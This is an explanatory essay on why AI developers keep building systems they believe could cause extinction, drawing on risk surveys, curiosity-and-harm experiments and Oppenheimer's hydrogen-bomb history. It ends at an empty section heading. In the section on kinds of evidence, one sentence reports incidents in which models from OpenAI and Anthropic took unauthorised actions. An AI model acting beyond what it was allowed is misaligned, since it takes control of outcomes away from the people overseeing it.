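# Why developers carry on with work they believe is dangerous: curiosity, competition and attempts at restraint

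## What needs explaining

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say in public that such systems could kill everyone, yet they keep building them. They work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These developers mostly fear superintelligence, a system that does not exist yet and would outdo humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers do not know how to make sure that such a system would do what people want, a problem the field calls alignment. The question of why people continue such work is older than AI, because nuclear physicists and biologists who alter viruses have been in a similar position.

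### What developers have said

The heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, put the worry on record in 2023 by signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence, to the effect that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a nonprofit, released it on 30 May with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The statement gives no probability, so someone could sign it while thinking the chance of extinction very small.

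Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a wider category than extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the public resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he added that the risk from present models is low.

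The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) give two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years. These estimates are not directly comparable with each other or with the earlier ones, because Williams's assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, Irving's has no time limit, Hubinger's covers ten years, and Amodei's covers more than extinction.

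In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson observes that the leading figures in AI write essays begging the world to make them slow down, and then most of them go back to work and build a more powerful model. Hubinger himself still works at Anthropic.

Many people do not share the fear. Franzen (2026), for instance, argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that any AI strong enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. But whoever is right, the developers' behaviour is puzzling if they believe what they say. If they do not, there is less to explain. Some observers, for example, took Hubinger's post for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

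### How common the belief is

A handful of quotable people could be outliers. The best check is the work of AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the fourth survey, which 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered in December 2024. The results came out in September 2026. One question asked about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity, and 1,489 people answered it, according to the Czech technology site Smartmania in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of them put the chance at one in ten or more. The mean was higher, at 18%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

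How AI Impacts recruited these people matters, because a survey that mainly drew worried researchers would produce worried answers. Grace describes the 2023 procedure in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and notes that the other rounds were very similar. Her team looked for the address of every author from five large conferences and one journal, and wrote individually to the around 20,000 people they found. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part, and in the latest round about a tenth did.

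Many researchers did not respond, and Grace's most useful evidence about the effect of this is a comparison within the 2023 sample. She looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who were unlikely to answer a survey out of alarm. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, which makes it hard to attribute the result to campaigners. Other biases could still affect it, since some researchers avoid the survey because they dislike its premise. The comparison also comes from a round with a higher response rate than the newest one.

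Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article on the 2023 round, also objected to the way AI Impacts framed its extinction question. Grace replies that the team put four differently worded questions about outcomes of this kind to randomly chosen groups, and every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. This supports the order of magnitude more than it supports any trend. On the plainest wording, 1,321 researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats for comparison with its own audience poll. The newer median of 10% is weak evidence of a rise, because one of the 2023 wordings already had a median of 10%, people asked for a probability of this sort tend to choose round numbers, and the newer mean is only slightly higher, at 18%.

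*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of the 2023 survey round by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Even so, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Grace treats the probabilities as rough guesses, but they do show that the worry is common among AI researchers.

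These survey results are much weaker evidence about the staff of frontier AI companies. Many people who publish at these conferences are academics, or work on problems far from superintelligence, and are not building what Hubinger fears. There seems to be no comparable survey of company employees. AIWI, an initiative for whistleblowers in AI, has invited staff at six companies to fill in an anonymous questionnaire and plans to publish a report. For now, the evidence is what individuals choose to disclose. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is an insider's impression that outsiders cannot check. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Smartmania notes that Palisade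 found them through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented, as Palisade concedes.

### Which cases are puzzling

People who do dangerous work may be in quite different states of mind, and most of those states need no exotic explanation.

Someone may carry on with dangerous work because they do not see the danger. The question of why people go on regardless arises only for known risks, which are dangers that the person taking them has recognised beforehand, whether or not they can put a number on them. Coxon's account of his two employers illustrates the difference. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the risks well and are "locked in a race to get there first". This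 is the view of one departing employee, but if he is right, staff at the two companies carry on for different reasons, and better information might change minds at OpenAI but would change little at Anthropic. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) (the last term is slang for one's probability of catastrophe), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be unconcerned because they know little about the subject, or they may never have been worried and so saw no reason to read about it.

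Any explanation also has to account for risk to others, meaning danger that falls on people who did not choose it. A climber without a rope risks only their own life, but an engineer at a frontier AI company, if Hubinger is right, also risks the lives of some eight billion other people, nearly all of whom had no say. Axios compares this to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison understates the problem, since passengers can decline to fly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey in several rounds) in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers and to governments and other rule-setting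 bodies. They also gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, where catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction.

Thrill-seeking or indifference to one's own safety might explain why a climber takes risks, but it does not obviously explain why someone would impose danger on strangers. Similarly, an experiment in which people accept pain for themselves may not apply when people accept it on behalf of others.

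The last distinction, and the easiest to miss, is between how likely an engineer thinks catastrophe is and how much they think their own work changes that likelihood. Believing there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't commit them to stopping, because two engineers who both give that estimate can disagree about what would happen if they left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 10% if an engineer stays. If it would be 11% without them, staying reduces the danger by one percentage point. If it would be 9%, staying adds a point, and they would need to expect some large benefit to justify it.

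Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is a real example of someone who carries on because he judges the work worthwhile. He puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high, but Smartmania reports that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risk. He may be wrong about *q*, but his conduct matches his judgement, so there is no failure of will to explain.

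Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting against one's own judgement of what would be best. The textbook example is a smoker who lights a cigarette after concluding that it isn't worth it. A researcher at an AI company shows weakness of will only if they have concluded that their own work makes things worse on balance, and they stay although they are free to leave. None of the current employees quoted above describes themselves this way, which might be because such cases are rare or because few people would admit to it in public.

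Two states of mind can be mistaken for weakness of will. First, a person may think that everyone should stop but that stopping alone would achieve nothing. The employees of several companies who signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow the whole field down could consistently hold both views. Second, the wish to continue may have biased a person's judgement. An engineer whose salary has raised their estimate of *q* without their noticing is still doing what they think best, so more willpower would not correct the error in their thinking.

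### What kinds of evidence there are

Four kinds of evidence bear on motive, and each has a different blind spot.

Developers' own accounts are the most direct evidence of what they believed, but much weaker evidence of why they acted. People do not always know their own motives, and developers have employers, reputations and consciences to protect. In her Palisade interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advises viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Testimony is more convincing when people with opposite interests agree. Coxon left Anthropic and Marks stayed, yet both say the companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. Marks also cites commercial pressure. Still, because they worked at the same company, they may have picked up the same explanation from the same conversations.

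Laboratory experiments can separate causes, which testimony cannot do. A psychologist can show that a motive such as curiosity is enough to make people accept a harm they foresee by changing one thing for a randomly chosen half of the participants and keeping everything else the same. But experiments lose realism because the harms have to be small and the participants have usually not spent a career on the question in front of them. They therefore cannot show how large a part the motive plays in an AI company.

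Surveys measure how widespread a belief is, subject to the problems of wording and silence described above. They can show that a researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction is not unusual, but not why that researcher continues the work, unless they include a question about it. Even then, the answers are still testimony, though from more people.

The record of institutions is what companies, governments and research fields did, and when. It is harder to fake than an interview, but an act can usually be explained by more than one motive. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, and that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August 2026. A company that had satisfied itself about safety would behave this way, but so would one that feared being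 overtaken. The record is better suited to showing whether a rule or a promise changed what anybody did.

### The candidate motives

A psychologist writing in Down To Earth gives three reasons why AI companies continue despite the danger: the expected benefits, the need to build dangerous systems to learn how to make them safe, and competition. The wider literature on dangerous research adds several more, and one person may have most of these reasons at once.

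- Curiosity, the desire for information for its own sake, may make finding out attractive even when the answer could do harm.
- A danger that people have lived with for years without being hurt may stop weighing on them.
- In an AI race, a competition in which developers gain by being first and can move faster by taking less care, a company may fear that caution will cost it its place.
- Developers may expect benefits, such as cures for diseases, that they think outweigh the danger.
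- They may believe that nobody can learn to make a dangerous system safe without building one.
- They may think that refusing would change nothing, because someone else would do the same work, perhaps less carefully.
- They may have found ways to switch off their own moral standards while acting against them, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement.
- Pay, friendships at work and professional standing may make leaving cost more than a person is willing to give up.

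## Experiments on curiosity and accepted harm

Curiosity is easier to study in a laboratory than most of the other candidate motives. An experimenter can offer someone information that comes with a small harm and see whether they accept. The information is usually non-instrumental, meaning that it cannot improve any decision or outcome for the person who seeks it. Examples include the answer to a trivia question and the result of a lottery that the player cannot influence. If people still accept the harm, their reason cannot be that the information is useful.

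### Two accounts of why people want to know

Psychologists have long described curiosity as a reaction to something missing. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace the idea to William James, who wrote of a gap in knowledge in 1890, and to Daniel Berlyne, who suggested in 1960 that uncertainty makes animals uncomfortable. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) developed the idea into a theory. He proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and that they experience the gap as a deprivation, somewhat like hunger. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense, fades quickly and goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it so often disappoints. People who seek an answer mainly to end a discomfort may give up more for it than it turns out to be worth.

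Later researchers have put more weight on the attraction of information than on the discomfort of lacking it, treating information as a reward in its own right, like food or money. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* describes lottery experiments in which people gave up part of their winnings, exerted themselves physically or endured pain to learn a result sooner, even though knowing it would not let them change it. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020) report in *The seductive lure of curiosity* that crows and monkeys also make sacrifices for advance news of a reward.

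FitzGibbon and colleagues doubt that a calm estimate of an answer's value could explain the riskier cases. They draw on addiction research, in which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguished "wanting" from "liking". A drug user may crave a dose intensely but get little pleasure from it. Berridge called this craving incentive salience. FitzGibbon and colleagues argue that an unanswered question can set off the same kind of urge. A person then wants to find out both because they expect the answer to be rewarding and because they feel an urge that does not depend on that expectation.

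The urge to know should be strongest when the answer is available at once, and some evidence supports this. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people were more willing to hear unflattering things about themselves immediately than later. The theory is less well supported on bodily state. Hunger makes food more tempting, so something should make information more tempting in the same way, but nobody has established what it is. Uncertainty is the obvious candidate, but it also raises people's calm estimate of an answer's value, so varying it can't show which of the two motives is at work. Evidence on how curiosity changes with the size of the gap in someone's knowledge is also inconsistent, which is a problem for Loewenstein's theory as well. Some studies find that people are most curious when they nearly know the answer, others when they know a moderate amount, and others when they know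 very little.

People may accept more harm to get an answer than the answer is worth to them, whether curiosity is more like an itch or an appetite, so that distinction matters little to the question of dangerous work. Eating makes people less hungry, whereas an answer often raises another question, and this difference probably does matter. FitzGibbon and colleagues point out that the search for knowledge can keep itself going in this way.

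### Shock pens, sounds and insects

The best-known experiments on curiosity and harm are by Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago and Bowen Ruan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their 2016 paper, *The Pandora Effect*, reports four experiments in which people exposed themselves to unpleasant things for no apparent benefit.

In one experiment, 54 students waited for what they thought was the real study. On the table were pens, supposedly left over from an earlier experiment, which they could click to pass the time. Some of the pens gave an electric shock, of about 60 volts according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016). One group had five pens with red stickers, which meant a shock, and five with green stickers, which meant none. The other group had ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some, but not all, contained batteries. Students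 with the yellow pens clicked about five of them. Students who knew what each pen would do clicked about one green pen and two red ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*.

Uncertainty raised the number of clicks from about three to five, but it may have raised the number of shocks by much less. If half of the yellow pens were live, five clicks would give about two and a half shocks on average, compared with two for the students who knew which pens were live. Those students also clicked live pens twice as often as safe ones, even though they knew they would get a shock. Perhaps they were bored, or wondered what the shock would feel like.

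Hsee and Ruan then gave students ten pens of each colour at once, and the students clicked more yellow pens than red or green ones. This makes boredom a less convincing explanation, because anyone who just wanted something to do could have clicked a green pen safely. It doesn't rule boredom out, since clicking a pen that is sure to do nothing does little to relieve it.

The effect also appeared in an experiment that used sounds instead of pens. According to Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*, 53 students sat in front of a screen with 48 buttons. A button marked "nails" played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, one marked "water" played running water, and one marked with a question mark was equally likely to play either. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked more buttons than students who saw mostly labelled ones (about 39 versus 28) and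 felt worse afterwards. Students who clicked more also felt worse, but this is weaker evidence because they may differ from the others in other ways.

In the remaining experiment, held online, participants could click to reveal obscured pictures of centipedes, cockroaches and silverfish. Again people clicked more, and felt worse, when they did not know what they would see. But participants clicked on fewer pictures and were happier when Hsee and Ruan first asked them to predict how they would feel about their choice.

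Hsee and Ruan conclude from these experiments that people want to resolve uncertainty regardless of the consequences, and will do so even when they expect the result to be bad. The pen experiments do not fully establish this, because a student with ten yellow pens could have hoped each time that the next one had no battery. If curiosity makes people optimistic about the odds, they are misjudging the risk, and accurate information might be enough to stop them.

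### Magic tricks at the risk of a shock

An experimenter must know what curious people believe the odds are to tell whether they misjudge a risk or knowingly accept it. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) measured those beliefs directly in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*.

The participants, young adults recruited at the University of Reading, watched short silent videos of magic tricks by professional magicians. After each trick they rated from 1 to 7 how curious they were about the solution. They then saw a wheel of fortune whose slices showed the odds of a gamble, which they could accept or refuse. The chance of losing ranged from one in six (16.7%) to five in six (83.3%) across five versions of the wheel. A win earned a token that raised their chance of seeing the magician's secret after the session, and a loss earned a token that raised the chance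 of a longer electric shock. On other trials the prize was food, and participants had eaten nothing for at least two hours beforehand.

The researchers set the shock for each person at a level that was uncomfortable but not painful, demonstrated it, and left the electrodes attached throughout. Nobody received a shock for losing, but most participants had expected one. In the later rounds of the study, where the researchers asked about it, 89% rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5.

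In the initial group of 32 people, the chance of a shock and the desire for the prize both affected decisions. Leaving out terms that made no detectable difference, the statistical model that Lau and colleagues fitted to these decisions was:

log-odds of accepting = constant − 0.79 × chance of shock + 0.75 × rating

The rating measures curiosity on the magic trials and appetite on the food trials, and both the rating and the risk are in the model's units. One extra unit of risk cut the odds of accepting by slightly more than half, and one extra unit of curiosity or appetite roughly doubled them, so a one-unit rise in both risk and rating left the odds almost unchanged. Curiosity predicted acceptance about as strongly as appetite did, and there was no sign in this group that it stopped predicting acceptance when the risk was high.

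A second group, of 29 people, did the same task, but after seeing the trick and the wheel they estimated their chance of winning before deciding whether to gamble. Their estimates followed the wheel closely, and curiosity made no detectable difference to them. For the magic tricks, the data favoured the model without curiosity by a Bayes factor of about 175 to 1, a measure of how much better one model accounts for the data than another. The more curious participants were very slightly more optimistic, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. A sample of 29 people could miss a slight bias, but it would have to be very small compared with the effect of the wheel.

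The participants judged the risk correctly and took it anyway. Curiosity changed how much risk they would accept, but not their estimate of it. If an engineer's curiosity works the same way, repeating the same warning would achieve little, because the engineer already believes it. Convincing them that the danger is greater than they think might still work, since participants refused more often as the chance of a shock rose.

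The experiment measures what people will risk for an answer, but it cannot show whether they acted against their better judgement or sincerely believed the answer was worth the risk. Someone who would rather risk a mild shock than go home without knowing how the trick was done may simply have an unusual preference.

Another 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. The team excluded two more who had accepted every gamble, because they had no refusals to compare. The researchers examined the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps process rewards. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, was more active while participants looked at a trick, question or food if they then accepted the gamble. Its upper part, the dorsal striatum, was also more active at the moment they decided to accept. The pattern was similar for curiosity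 and food. Lau and colleagues interpret it as incentive salience, in which seeing an unexplained trick sets off an urge that carries over into the choice.

The scans are much weaker evidence than the choices. They are correlational, so they do not show that the brain activity caused anyone to gamble. The full statistical path from rating through both brain regions to the decision only just passed the usual threshold (P = 0.044). Lau and colleagues accept that the striatum does more than process rewards. Even if the activity does reflect a reward, it might be a calm estimate of an answer's value rather than an urge. None of this affects the finding that curious people accepted more risk.

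### Regret and poor self-knowledge

If people who took these risks were acting on their real preferences, they should not mind having found out. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactual curiosity, the wish to know what would have happened if one had chosen differently. In the case they studied, the answer nearly always disappoints.

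The analysis covered 38 people who played a computer game in which they chose how far to inflate a balloon. A bigger balloon earned more points, but it burst and earned nothing if inflated past a limit that changed at random. After each round, players could ask to see what the limit had been, though this could mean waiting up to six seconds. A player whose balloon had not burst would almost always learn that they could have won more.

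Players asked to see the limit on 52% of the rounds they had won, compared with 40% of the rounds they had lost. They then rated how their mood had changed, on a scale from −10 (worse) to 10 (better). After a win, the average was −0.42 if they had looked and 0.47 if they had not. The more they had missed out on, the worse they felt. The difference between the two averages is small, and because players chose when to look, the rounds in which they looked may have differed in other ways from those in which they did not.

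The information may have been useful to players. The researchers count it as non-instrumental because each balloon's limit was random, but players inflated the next balloon further after learning that they had missed a lot, so they seem to have used the limit to guide their next attempt. Someone who does not know how large the balloons tend to get could reasonably want to find out. In this study, the dorsal striatum and part of the midbrain were more active when players chose to look, but the main part of the ventral striatum showed no significant difference, so what happens in the brain is not settled.

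People also seem to underestimate how often they will give in to curiosity. Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, tested this in six online experiments with 579 people. Participants played a card game in which a card turned over after five seconds and might win them points. They could pay to see it sooner, although this did not change the card or shorten the round. Before each block of rounds, they predicted what share of the cards they would reveal early. Across the first five experiments, with 243 people, the predictions were on average 6.6 percentage points too low, even though participants made as many as 18 of them and could observe their own behaviour in between.

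An error of under seven points is modest, and the evidence for it has some weaknesses. Kim and colleagues did not preregister any of the experiments, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance. They decided to pool the first five only after seeing unexpected differences between them, and one of the five did not show a significant effect on its own. However, they say they reported every experiment of this kind that they ran.

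In their sixth experiment, with 336 people, Kim and colleagues had half of the participants play without making a prediction, because they suspected that asking for one might itself change behaviour. These participants revealed more cards than those who predicted first, by about a third of a standard deviation. Predicting first therefore reduced information seeking, as it had in Hsee and Ruan's experiment with insects, and might be one way to restrain curiosity.

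The two results may have different causes. The people looking at insects had to imagine how they would feel, which could have drawn their attention to the harm. The card players only had to guess a frequency, and may then have tried to match their guess. In both experiments, the prediction came immediately before the choice. Neither shows how long the effect lasts, or whether it would persist if people made the same prediction every week at work.

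### How well the findings hold up

No independent team seems to have published a direct repeat of the pen experiments, so support for them depends on similar findings from other researchers using different methods. Some studies have produced such findings. *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 40 people would endure low, moderate or high pain to learn the result of a coin flip immediately. They were willing to do so, although knowing early could not change the outcome. These participants experienced actual pain, whereas those in the magic-trick experiments risked a shock that never came. The study is also valuable because it comes from researchers in Melbourne, while Kou Murayama is an author of the magic-trick, card and balloon studies.

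People also choose to look at disturbing pictures. In an experiment by Suzanne Oosterwijk, which FitzGibbon and colleagues describe, participants decided which of two small images to enlarge. They picked the negative one, such as an open wound or a war scene, at least 30% of the time.

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports experiments in which people could give themselves electric shocks while they were supposed to be enjoying their own thoughts. The Pandora experiments suggest that people would prefer shocks of uncertain strength, but these experiments found no clear preference for them. Most participants tried every type of shock on offer, and many said afterwards that they had been curious, for instance about how two shocks would differ. This is still curiosity about something harmful, but it looks more like exploration than an urge to settle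 one nagging question.

In three experiments on lotteries, *Curiosity or savouring?* found that people were more curious when the outcome was more uncertain, and more curious about gains than about losses. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* repeated both findings. *The demand for and avoidance of information* describes curiosity, but also the tendency of some people to avoid questions they dislike thinking about. A researcher who is afraid of what they might find therefore has a reason to avoid finding out, even if they are also curious.

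An earlier paper reported that curiosity makes people more self-indulgent in unrelated decisions, such as which of two gyms to join. Joe and Leif (2020) tested this claim in a preregistered study with 3,007 people, which they reported in *Data Replicada #4* on Data Colada, their blog that checks published findings. The original instructions had told the curious group to make a choice in keeping with their exploratory mood, and the effect appeared only when those instructions were included. The test was imperfect, because more people dropped out of the curious group than out of the comparison group. The result doesn't bear on the Pandora experiments, which concern what people do to satisfy the curiosity they are feeling, but it counts against any suggestion that curiosity makes people reckless in general.

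A related finding has better support. *Choice Boosts Curiosity* (Romero Verdugo, van Lieshout and colleagues, 2022) found that people are more curious about outcomes they have chosen themselves, and a student project later obtained consistent results. If this also holds outside the laboratory, it would affect researchers more than most people, since many of them choose their own problems.

### From the laboratory to the developer

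Hsee has suggested that his results may apply to dangerous research. He told Chicago Booth Review that people develop weapons of mass destruction and learn to manipulate the human genome for obvious reasons such as security and health. But he asked whether they might also do it just to satisfy their curiosity, without paying enough attention to the risks. This remains a conjecture. Hsee and Ruan's experiments involved pens, sounds and insects, and no participant made decisions about research.

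The most obvious objection is that the stakes in the laboratory are tiny. Lau and colleagues varied how likely the shock was but always kept it mild. People soon lose interest in useless information when they have to give up more to get it. In the card game, where the prize was 50 or 100 points, so few people would give up 20 points to look early that Kim and colleagues dropped that option from one of their experiments. In the balloon game, players were less likely to look when they would have to wait longer, and the longest wait was six seconds. If a delay of a few seconds puts people off, curiosity about a trivial fact is far too weak to outweigh a chance of human extinction.

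Still, this comparison is not quite a fair test of the conjecture, because curiosity about the problem someone has spent their career on may be far stronger than curiosity about a card. An engineer who thinks their own work adds little to the risk of extinction may also need only a little curiosity to carry on. The experiments do not measure how much curiosity contributes to that decision.

The experiments also did not test whether people would put others at risk to satisfy their curiosity, since the curious person was always the one who got the shock, the unpleasant noise or the regret. People might be more careful if a stranger would suffer instead, out of conscience, or less careful, because they would not feel the harm themselves. An experimenter could test this by having someone else receive the shock.

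Moreover, what developers learn from their work is useful. It can lead to products, publications and promotion, and perhaps to safer systems. In an AI company, curiosity is mixed with the desire for these rewards. A person who will risk a shock to understand a card trick would presumably also risk one for a discovery that makes their name, but nobody could tell from their behaviour how much of their motivation was curiosity.

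The average age in each of the magic-trick study's three samples was between 20 and 22, and men made up a quarter or less of each. Kim and colleagues recruited through an online platform, so the attraction of useless information is not limited to students who need course credits. Hsee and Ruan describe scientists as highly curious, and if they are right, experiments on ordinary volunteers may understate the effect among them. But the participants had a few seconds to decide about something they had just seen, while many AI researchers have had years to think about their work.

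That difference in time may be the most important one, because incentive salience is an urge for something available now. It could well explain why a researcher runs one more experiment late in the evening, but it is less suited to explaining why they accept a job, plan a year-long project and turn up every morning. A more promising explanation for those choices is that answers raise new questions, so a researcher always sees another gap in their knowledge. No experiment described here lasted long enough to test that explanation.

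Hsee and Ruan's participants clicked less once they had thought about how they would feel. Yet the developers who give a 10% chance of extinction have already thought about the consequences, and some have published their estimates. If curiosity is a large part of what keeps them working, it has persisted despite this forecasting. Perhaps a general forecast about the next decade does not have the same effect as a specific one made just before a decision. Or perhaps curiosity is a smaller part of their motivation than the experiments with pens and magic tricks suggest.

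## What scientists have said about the pull of discovery

Some of the people who built nuclear weapons later talked about whether curiosity had kept them working on the bomb, which nobody can test by experiment. They had spent years on the work, while participants in the curiosity experiments had only a few seconds, so their remarks bear on a question those experiments left open. A few AI developers have said similar things. Most of these people had a reputation to protect, and some were recalling events from decades earlier.

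### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

The most famous remark is by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, during the Second World War. In April 1954 he told a government board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

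Oppenheimer was explaining why he had changed his mind about a different weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It fuses light atoms, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split heavy ones, and physicists understood from the beginning that only the amount of fuel would limit its power. The historians Galison and Bernstein (1989) show in *In any light* that few of the scientists involved held a steady view of it. Oppenheimer supported work on this "Super" during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported it again, with some doubts, from early 1947. He opposed it again after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

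That October Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission wanted to know whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build the Super, and all eight members present said no. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote that the weapon was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer and five others signed a separate annex that included the words "a super bomb should never be produced", according to Time's *National Affairs*. Yet Oppenheimer recalled in his written statement to the board, reprinted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), that the committee had given a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

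President Truman decided in favour of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, but over the following year its prospects got worse. The existing design relied on the heat of an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the reaction would die out. Adding tritium, a much rarer form of hydrogen, would help, but the chairman of the Commission warned that making enough of it for one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more atomic bombs. Ulam recalled that the bad news once brought Edward Teller, the weapon's most persistent advocate, to tears, and wrote that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties".

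In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way round the problem. They would use energy carried by the atomic bomb's x-rays to compress the fuel to a very high density, instead of only heating it. Oppenheimer warmly supported the new approach when the Commission and its advisers met at Princeton that June, according to Teller, who had no wish to flatter him. A year later Teller told the FBI that he hoped to see Oppenheimer off the advisory committee.

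Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony may not show that an elegant design overcame his conscience, because he had a strong reason to tell the story that way. The hearing was to decide whether he could keep his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the matters held against him. By saying that he had opposed a poor design and then accepted a good one, he could present himself as a conscientious technical adviser. If he had said that he opposed the weapon because it was evil, his critics could have argued that he had gone on obstructing the president's policy.

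He made the remark on 13 April, while his own lawyer was questioning him. Polenberg also records him using the phrase "technically so sweet" three days later. Under cross-examination, he conceded that the annex he signed had opposed the programme itself and not just its speed. According to Time's *The Atom*, the official findings were that he had objected on moral and political grounds as well as technical ones. A purely technical account of his change of mind therefore leaves out his moral and political objections.

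Oppenheimer's remark served as a defence, but it could still be true. He said "you" rather than "I", and he described a professional habit of making something work and then arguing about it, not a craving to know. That description fits the atomic bomb fairly well, because Galison and Bernstein found that virtually no scientist challenged the project before Germany's defeat. It is a poor fit for the hydrogen bomb, which physicists argued about fiercely in 1949, before anybody knew how to build it. Oppenheimer himself kept arguing after the design became "sweet". In 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that tried to head off the first full-scale test, hoping that the United States and the Soviet Union could still agree to ban the weapon.

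The new design did change minds, and Galison and Bernstein think that some physicists found it attractive for purely technical reasons. However, if American physicists could build the bomb, Soviet physicists could too, so it became more attractive and more urgent at the same time. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, opposed the weapon but had always said he would work on it if the Soviets might get it first, and he joined the effort after the breakthrough. For a physicist who left no such statement, the timing is consistent with curiosity, fear of the Soviets or both.

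Bethe first agreed to consult on the hydrogen bomb project in 1950, after war broke out in Korea, while still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible. Ulam wrote that he never thought it immoral to calculate physical phenomena. He believed that people should not start projects with possibly horrible ends, but that once such a possibility exists, it is better to examine whether it is real. Someone can hold this view and sincerely hope that the weapon is impossible. But when nobody knows how to build a weapon, finding out whether it can work is a large part of making it work. Ulam's calculations helped to show that the old design would fail, and he then supplied one of the ideas behind the new one.

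Many physicists stayed away from hydrogen bomb work. John Wheeler founded a second group at Princeton because too few theorists would go to Los Alamos. In March 1951 he tried to recruit his former student Richard Feynman, telling him there was at least a 40% chance of war by September. He also mocked the "hair-shirt philosophy" of many nuclear physicists, who, he said, thought that because nuclear physics was interesting, they mustn't do it in wartime. Feynman declined. If Wheeler described his colleagues fairly, some of them avoided the work because it attracted them. But the new bomb design was secret and only weeks old, so Feynman may not have known how attractive the problem had become.

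### Rotblat and the people who stayed

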